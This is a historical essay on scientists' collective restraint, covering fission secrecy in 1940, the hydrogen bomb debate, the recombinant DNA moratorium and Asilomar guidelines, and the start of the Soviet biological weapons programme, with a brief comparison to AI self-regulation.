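The most important result that physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work. When Szilard proposed keeping the absorption figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and at his request Fermi did not publish.

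In Germany, Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite at more than twice Fermi's value, probably because his sample contained impurities such as boron. German physicists turned to heavy water, a much scarcer moderator, and never got enough of it. Two members of the Paris group who had escaped to Britain also overestimated graphite's absorption, but British physicists could eventually check the figure against Fermi's.

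Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and his caution seems right. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army researchers learned that impurities in the graphite were the problem, and that they preferred heavy water because purifying graphite looked too expensive.

The physicists still could not stop a colleague who saw no danger in publishing. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to withhold it. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

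Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors through a National Research Council committee to send him papers on fission before printing them. He and a few colleagues reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, expecting them to be published eventually with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful.

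Several things had changed since 1939. Editors could now stop a paper even if its author saw no danger in publishing it. Breit needed only American journals to cooperate, because the war had already ended publication in Britain and France. Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The committee's work soon became easier because most American physicists joined secret war projects and had few papers to submit.

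But the lack of publications led Soviet physicists to suspect a secret bomb project. Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 while serving in the Soviet air force. He found no response to his discovery, and nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* adds that Kurchatov and his colleagues also noticed the drop in papers, and tried harder to convince Moscow of the danger. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project in 1941, so Flerov's letter was not the only warning.

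Szilard wanted this secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to stop research, and he was pressing the American government to move faster. The physicists of 1940 stopped publishing for a time but continued their research, and the secrecy helped their own side build the weapon first.

### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb was a harder test of restraint, because its opponents wanted their own government to give up a weapon. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite the fusion of light nuclei such as deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a larger explosion, with no obvious limit. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American weapons program, and one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, responded to the test by calling for an effort on the hydrogen bomb, known as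 the "Super", comparable to the wartime atomic bomb project.

The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In the committee's report of October 30, 1949, none of the eight members present supported a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they thought that using it would mean exterminating civilians, and they were unsure whether it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs.

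Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would set an example of limits on war.

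Fermi and Rabi wrote separately that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors. The majority's position was more absolute than Oppenheimer later suggested. In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the opposition could not have been permanent and unqualified, but conceded that in its statement the majority opposed the program itself and not just a crash effort.

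The advisers were asking the country to give up little military power. In the same report they recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and studies of how to produce more fissionable material. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, estimated what the Super would add (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as a Super against any realistic target. A Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium, a form of hydrogen, would take up reactor time that could produce four more. Building one therefore meant giving up eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other requirements, DuBridge judged that a Super would destroy only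 two or three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, used this kind of arithmetic to argue against the advisers. He saw no moral difference between using one Super and using 143 atomic bombs to destroy the same 1,000 square miles.

### Teller, Strauss and Truman's decision

Teller had been working on the Super since the war. In 1945 he told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. In October 1949 he warned colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviet Union demonstrated one first, the American situation would be "hopeless". Strauss told President Truman that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

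For Teller and Strauss, the worst possible outcome was for the United States to hold back while the Soviet Union went ahead. The advisers thought this would be tolerable, because atomic bombs would still deter an attack. If they were right, the United States could safely hold back without trusting Stalin. Fermi and Rabi left unclear whether atomic bombs would be enough, because their conditional pledge suggested that the country might need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union built one.

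The commission split three to two against proceeding. Its chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman the members' views in a memorandum published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. All five accepted that the Soviet Union knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the United States. They also agreed that an all-out program would need scientists' support, and doubted it could get that unless scientific leaders understood and supported the policy. Even Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners in favor, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control before going ahead.

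Truman asked three officials for a recommendation: Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson supported the hydrogen bomb. Acheson had heard Oppenheimer's case against it but could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On January 31, 1950, the three officials recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting and announced the decision that day. In a poll around that time, 73 percent supported it and 18 percent opposed it.

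Days later, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York, twelve prominent physicists called the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations. They included Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, as well as Weisskopf and Pegram, who had argued over secrecy in 1939. But they asked only for a pledge that the United States would not use the bomb first, and did not call on physicists to refuse to build it.

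### The refusals and what became of them

Some physicists still refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing it was morally wrong and unwise, though war might change his mind. Richard Feynman declined to join, and Julian Schwinger would not come as things stood. Bradbury complained that the lack of enthusiasm among men like Oppenheimer and Bethe was affecting people they influenced. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that theoretical work was proceeding within "severe limits set by insufficient manpower".

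Most of this resistance soon faded. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to advise the project, though Bethe still hoped the bomb would prove impossible. Fermi also went to Los Alamos, where his calculations with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the existing design would fail. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a design that worked, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe had always said he would help if the Soviet Union might get the weapon first, and he now joined the effort. Oppenheimer also supported the new design, and later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterward.

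On November 1, 1952, the United States tested a fusion device called Mike, which was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. In November 1949 the commission had estimated that development would take at least three years, so the shortage of physicists does not seem to have delayed the test much. Teller thought opposition had caused a much longer delay, and testified in 1954 that the country could have had the weapon about four years earlier with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945. His estimate seems doubtful, because nobody had a workable design until 1951 and fast electronic computers were only just becoming available during preparations for the test.

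Opposing the hydrogen bomb also carried personal risks. In 1952 Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge to the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, after supporters of the bomb had campaigned against Oppenheimer. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was a central issue. Many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer, but they could not restore Oppenheimer's clearance.

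### Whether the United States missed a chance

*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York 1975) considers what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, so he knew the technology firsthand. In his best case, the Super would have been invented late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate limits on it, since both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. York gave this much less than an even chance.

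York then supposes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In the real world it tested a partly thermonuclear bomb of a few hundred kilotons in August 1953, and a true superbomb in November 1955. York assumes that the 1953 test would have set off an American crash program, with better computers and more preliminary research than the real one had in 1950. He compares the dates of the first superbomb tests in three worlds:

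| | American test | Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **Most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **Worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, Soviet physicists would have taken longer because they would not have learned from an American test that a much better design existed. In the worst alternative, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. York thinks this would not have mattered, because it takes years to turn a prototype into a large arsenal, and the United States had greater production capacity. The United States would also have had many atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design it tested in 1952.

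Later evidence weakens the hope that Moscow would have followed an American example of restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined a group working on it in 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead either way. York had also suggested that fallout from the Mike test might have given Soviet physicists useful clues, but they later said they had learned nothing from it. They still knew that the Americans had made an enormous explosion, and so that a better design was possible.

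York's main claim does not depend on Soviet restraint, so this evidence does not refute it. He argues that the United States could have waited safely, and that a small chance of avoiding the weapon was worth the small risk.

A greater difficulty is that a president might not have been able to keep to such a policy. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March, partly out of fear that Fuchs had revealed something vital about the Super, Truman secretly approved preparations for production. The Korean War began in June. A decision to abstain would probably not have lasted the year, and Galison and Bernstein call Truman's original decision "virtually inevitable".

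A better chance may have come in 1952, when a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer tried to prevent the first American thermonuclear test and proposed a ban on all such tests. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of a design without a full test, and each could probably detect the other's tests from a distance, so they could have verified a ban without inspectors. The panel found no support in Washington, and the Mike test went ahead four months before Stalin died. Nobody knows whether his successors would have accepted a ban while neither side had the weapon, because the United States never offered them one.

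### Withholding papers and withholding labor

An agreement to withhold papers can fail as soon as one group publishes, as the Paris group did. But those who join give up fairly little, since they can continue their research and claim the credit later. Journal editors can hold back a paper by a colleague who does not see the danger. A government that wants the results for itself will also welcome the scientists' silence.

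A large project may struggle if enough skilled people refuse to work on it, even if not everyone refuses. The Super was short of theorists for a year, but Teller and Ulam wanted to work on it, and their idea solved the central problem. The refusers also had no support from those who controlled the work, because the government that wanted the bomb paid for the research, ran the laboratories and decided who could see the secrets. Bethe's refusal lasted only while there was peace and the weapon looked out of reach, and within about a year neither was true.

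The case is weaker evidence against collective refusal than it may seem, because nobody organized one. The physicists who refused did so individually, for their own reasons and on their own terms. Physicists would have had the most influence before January 1950, while the commission doubted that an all-out program could succeed without them. A public promise by Bethe, Fermi and a few dozen others not to work on it might have made Truman hesitate.

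Secrecy made such a promise hard to organize. The argument over the hydrogen bomb was secret until the press reported it in November 1949, and Truman then forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. Physicists had chosen secrecy in 1940, but after the war the law required it, and it now prevented those who knew most about the hydrogen bomb from making their case publicly.

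## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rise of biotechnology companies

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists organized a collective refusal, whereas the physicists who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb had done so individually. The biologists published a list of experiments that they said nobody should do for the time being, and as far as anyone knows, nobody did them. Two years later one of the signatories co-founded a company to sell products made with the same technique, so the case also shows what happened to a scientific norm once there was money to be made.

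### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from different sources with an enzyme that leaves sticky ends, then join the pieces. They usually insert the gene they want to copy into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene as it multiplies, a process biologists call cloning. Sometimes the bacterium also makes the protein that the gene encodes.

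The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that such a bacterium might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after consulting other scientists he agreed to postpone putting the genes into *E. coli*.

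Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of the delay. By June 1972 Mertz had found a very easy way to join DNA molecules, and had made some that could in theory have replicated in *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried this, she said she had destroyed the molecules because of the hazard. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how others then moved ahead with material that seemed safer. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes from bacterial plasmids. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then helped them clone a frog gene without telling Berg, who was upset to lose priority.

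Other scientists made up for some of the lost credit by awarding Berg a Nobel Prize in 1980, though Mertz did not share it. They could not reassign the patents on gene cloning, which went to Cohen and Boyer.

### The 1974 letter

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a conference, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

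They did so in a letter to *Science* that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

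The signatories also urged caution, but not a halt, in cloning animal DNA, since it might contain sequences like those of tumor viruses. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that the risk was only potential and that worthwhile experiments would be delayed.

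The list of deferred experiments was specific, and the wait would probably be short because a meeting was planned. The list left out the experiments with the most obvious commercial uses, which involved putting useful animal genes into bacteria. Boyer and Cohen, who were among the people best able to do the deferred work, both signed.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997) also found no known violations. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments already under way. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a quiet breach could have gone unnoticed. But scientists would have had trouble claiming credit for results obtained by breaking the moratorium, and they had to wait only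 seven months to do much of the work openly.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the guests, mostly molecular biologists. About 60 came from abroad, including a group from the Soviet Union, whose government was secretly expanding its biological weapons program.

They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the group's members which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

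Two things helped the scientists agree. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which would let the work resume with much less risk. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued, and that the government would have a say whatever they decided. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, writes that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organizers spent the night drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen.

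In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of an experiment:

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
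| **Low** | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| **Moderate** | Cloning DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| **High** | Giving virulent human pathogens resistance to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

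Scientists still had to put off cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues expected to revise the scheme as they learned more.

Within a day of the Asilomar conference, NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. In June 1976 NIH replaced those rules with stricter guidelines. NIH's own laboratories had to follow them, and so did any grantee or contractor that wanted NIH money.

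NIH's control over grants gave it influence even over people who thought the danger was imaginary. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly said so, but his laboratory followed the guidelines anyway. When an environmental group discovered that a required document was missing from NIH's files, NIH suspended Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months before clearing him. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He lost several grants, resigned as department head, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new applications.

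### Patents, Genentech and the insulin race

Commercial interest began before the moratorium. In May 1974 a *New York Times* article on the frog experiment described bacteria that might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who handled patents at Stanford, read it and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Cohen filed the internal paperwork a month before the Berg letter appeared, and Stanford submitted the application in November, during the moratorium.

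The patent application was not a breach, because the signatories had only agreed to put off experiments. But according to Yi, Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and most of the participants at Asilomar did not know about it. Cohen refused to discuss it when a colleague asked him there. The patents eventually had more than 200 licensees and earned the two universities over $100 million, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

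In April 1976 Boyer and a venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs using recombinant DNA. Its first big target was human insulin. At the time, manufacturers extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Boyer's competitors included Howard Goodman and William Rutter, also at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert at Harvard.

The race soon led to a breach of the guidelines. In January 1977 NIH's committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but nobody could use it until NIH's director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, heard about the approval by telephone and, not knowing that certification was a separate step, used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. On February 4 the group learned that NIH had not certified it. They made no new clones, but they kept studying the ones they had until early March and confirmed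 that they had cloned a mammalian gene for the first time. They later destroyed the clones and, after NIH certified another plasmid in April, used it to clone the gene again. They announced their success in May without mentioning the breach.

Rutter told NIH's deputy director by telephone, but later testified that he meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose." The public found out in September, when *Science* reported it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team under the same rules was taking much longer. NIH took no further action. In a 1995 patent case, a federal judge found that the group had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4.

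The breach endangered nobody, as pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it. But it happened in a laboratory that depended on NIH's money, within seven months of the guidelines taking effect. To an observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time, it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Both scientific priority and money motivated these researchers, and the two motives are hard to separate. David Martin, a UCSF microbiologist, blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" for souring relations between colleagues.

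Genentech changed its method because of the same rules. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, because human DNA might carry hidden viruses. Boyer did not want to work in one, and had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. Genentech therefore hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch. A synthetic gene contained no unknown human DNA, so the strictest rules did not apply. By September 1978 Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract to develop it. That same month Gilbert's team took its equipment to a high-containment laboratory in England, where contamination led the team to clone rat insulin again by mistake.

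The guidelines therefore helped determine who won, and the winner used a method that avoided the feared hazard, because the guidelines addressed a particular danger and there was another way to make the same product. If they had ruled out work on insulin altogether, Genentech would have had a strong reason to ignore them.

### Private firms and the failed bills

In 1976 the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only research that NIH supported, so Genentech, which used private money, could legally have ignored them. Cohen told worried colleagues that Stanford would make its licensees follow the guidelines, but the first patent was not issued until December 1980, too late to affect the insulin race. Cook-Deegan nonetheless found that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. They had good reasons to do so, since an accident could have led to lawsuits or a much stricter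 law.

Such a law looked likely in 1977. Local governments were imposing their own restrictions, and members of Congress had introduced two bills by March and would introduce fourteen more over the next few years. Officials in the Carter administration also wanted legislation, partly so that the same rules would apply to everyone.

No bill passed. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons: NIH added nonscientists to its committee, evidence was growing that the risk was low, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard's administrators wanted any federal law to override stricter local rules. Watson now called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of, and Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous,"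 according to the history magazine Distillations.

The UCSF group had discovered its breach at the height of this debate. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, Congress might have passed a law with tighter central control. A senior NIH official had known about the breach since March. NIH was supposed to punish violations, but it also wanted to show Congress that self-regulation worked, which gave it a reason to keep this one quiet.

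### Why NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH made no substantial change to its guidelines until the end of 1978, then loosened them repeatedly over the next few years. Its defenders say it was responding to evidence. Critics suspect that scientists and companies simply wanted to be rid of the rules.

New evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than feared. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Other researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes with other organisms in nature, so some of the feared combinations were probably not new. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would usually fail to make working proteins from natural animal genes.

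The most direct test was published in March 1979, shortly after the first relaxation. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumor virus, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, and none of the mice became infected. The experiment resembled the accident Pollack had feared in 1971, but with mice instead of people.

The evidence for commercial pressure is mostly circumstantial. Eli Lilly signed its contract with Genentech a few months before the first relaxation of the controls, and drug companies had an obvious interest in growing bacteria in tanks far larger than 10 liters. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly recalled that work on insulin began before there were federal guidelines for production on that scale. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that fear of losing ground to foreign competitors helped weaken the controls. She also pointed out that the specialists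 at Falmouth had concentrated on whether *E. coli* could start an epidemic, leaving other hazards, such as those to laboratory workers, less settled.

New evidence seems to explain the first relaxation better than commercial pressure does. If commercial pressure had been enough, NIH would probably have relaxed the guidelines in 1976 or 1977, when the insulin race was most intense. Instead, they were strict enough in those years to make Genentech change its plans. The company also needed a relaxation less than its academic competitors did, since it was not bound by the guidelines and had found a way around the most burdensome of them.

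Pressure probably affected how quickly people accepted the evidence. Almost everyone who knew enough to judge the risk also wanted to do the experiments, and nobody with comparable expertise and funding had a career interest in finding new dangers. Their conclusion has held up well, as no known outbreak has come from the kinds of experiment that worried Berg's committee. But if the evidence had been mixed, they probably would not have kept the rules in place against their own interests.

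### What made agreement possible

The field was small enough that most of its leading researchers could fit into one conference hall. A few laboratories, several of them at Stanford and UCSF, had the enzymes and plasmids that everyone else needed. Public bodies paid for nearly all the research, with NIH dominant in the United States and the Medical Research Council in Britain, so a handful of officials could turn the scientists' recommendations into rules. The scientists also feared outside regulation if they did not regulate themselves.

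Above all, the scientists agreed before anyone had a product to sell. By 1977, the insulin race had begun and researchers were less patient. In 2000, veterans of Asilomar met there again with lawyers, ethicists and historians. They concluded that the original approach would no longer work, partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests.

### The critics of Asilomar

Critics argue that the scientists found it easy to agree because they had left out most of what was in dispute. David Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not invite him. The conference also never formally discussed an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active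 scientists, which asked that the moratorium continue until the public had a say.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on a long line of criticism of the Asilomar conference's narrow focus. It argues that the people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, get to decide what counts as a risk, while everyone else can only react. Berg defended the narrow focus and attributed the conference's success to concentrating on plausible risks that experts could address.

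Berg was probably right that a conference on eugenics, weapons and patents would not have agreed on anything in four days. But this does not explain why the public had no part in deciding how much biological risk was acceptable. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted some recombinant DNA research in 1976 and asked a panel of residents with no expertise in the field to study the question. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH's, and the council agreed. Ordinary people could understand the issue, and involving them did not lead to a ban.

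The critics' argument about money is stronger. Who would own the technique was still unsettled when the conference met, and a few attendees knew it. If the others had known, they might have asked what would happen when a company wanted to do something that NIH's grantees were not allowed to do.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want AI researchers to regulate themselves often cite Asilomar, and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles came out of a meeting at the same conference center. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compares the two cases in detail. It found that the biologists also faced a novel and speculative danger, with little evidence and no standard way to assess it. The main difference it identified was that leading biologists organized the response themselves, whereas AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI. That difference has since narrowed, as the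 appeals of 2026 show.

The comparison with AI is fair up to a point. In 1974, the biologists stopped their experiments before anyone had been hurt, and persuaded colleagues who thought the danger was exaggerated to stop too. Their moratorium is evidence that scientists will sometimes give up exciting work because of a hypothetical risk.

The conference was only partly responsible for the restraint that followed. From 1976 the guidelines depended on a funder that did not sell insulin and could withdraw money from almost anyone who disobeyed. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so they would have to withhold money from work they hope to profit from. They also already have products and customers, so AI researchers who stopped now would be more like the insulin teams in 1977 than Berg's committee in 1974.

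The biologists also had a safer way to continue within about a year, using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they could test the feared dangers on mice. AI researchers can test models for dangerous abilities, but they have no agreed equivalent of those bacteria. Genentech's use of a synthetic gene suggests that voluntary limits are more likely to hold when they target a specific danger and leave companies another way to make money, which a general slowdown would not do.

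Recombinant DNA also turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, so biologists could relax the rules around the time companies began to need them relaxed. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the norm would have survived if the danger had been real and the profits just as large.

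## The Soviet biological weapons programme

While molecular biologists were agreeing on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the Soviet government was secretly recruiting other scientists to use the same techniques in weapons. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons during the same period, but kept the program going until the Soviet Union collapsed. The program employed some of the country's best scientists, and most of their colleagues abroad did not know what they were working on.

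### The American renunciation and the treaty

The United States had its own biological weapons program until 1969, and many American scientists opposed it. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, encouraged more than 5,000 of them to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). After Richard Nixon became president, his adviser Henry Kissinger consulted Meselson, whom he knew from Harvard. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced the end of the offensive program. The government destroyed its stocks and converted laboratories at Fort Detrick, the main research center, to cancer research.

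The petitioners had an easier task than the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, because the US government did not much want biological weapons. Nixon's National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the country did not need them.

Britain had also given up its biological weapons, and it proposed a treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union first opposed the idea, then changed its position in 1971 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council,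 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's program.

### Ovchinnikov and the generals

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stalled. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that most top military officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant, and that the high command considered closing it. Soviet biology was also far behind. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and until 1964 biologists could not openly teach it.

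Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and ambitious Party member, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. He had concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to promote it as a source of weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

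Ovchinnikov reportedly made his case in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, modeled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. The evidence for the memorandum is secondhand, because Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected from the program, heard about it from friends in the Academy but never read it. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the person who did most to win the government's support. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who admires him, also credits him with persuading the leadership, but calls the subject "biosecurity."

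Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the existing program and was defending it against colleagues who thought it useless. Smirnov stood to keep his directorate, while Ovchinnikov could gain money and influence for his field. Few people could challenge them, because the Politburo left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defense and very few officers or officials were cleared to know the program existed.

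The government issued a top-secret decree on military biotechnology in 1971. In 1974 it issued another to speed up the use of biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so Ovchinnikov got support for civilian biology as well. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons research but valued it for the political power it gave him and the funds it let him hand out.

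### Working for Biopreparat

In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organization but was funded, supervised and mostly staffed by the Ministry of Defense. Its apparent business was medical and veterinary products, and many of its sites did make them, for domestic use and export. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole weapons program at 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat.

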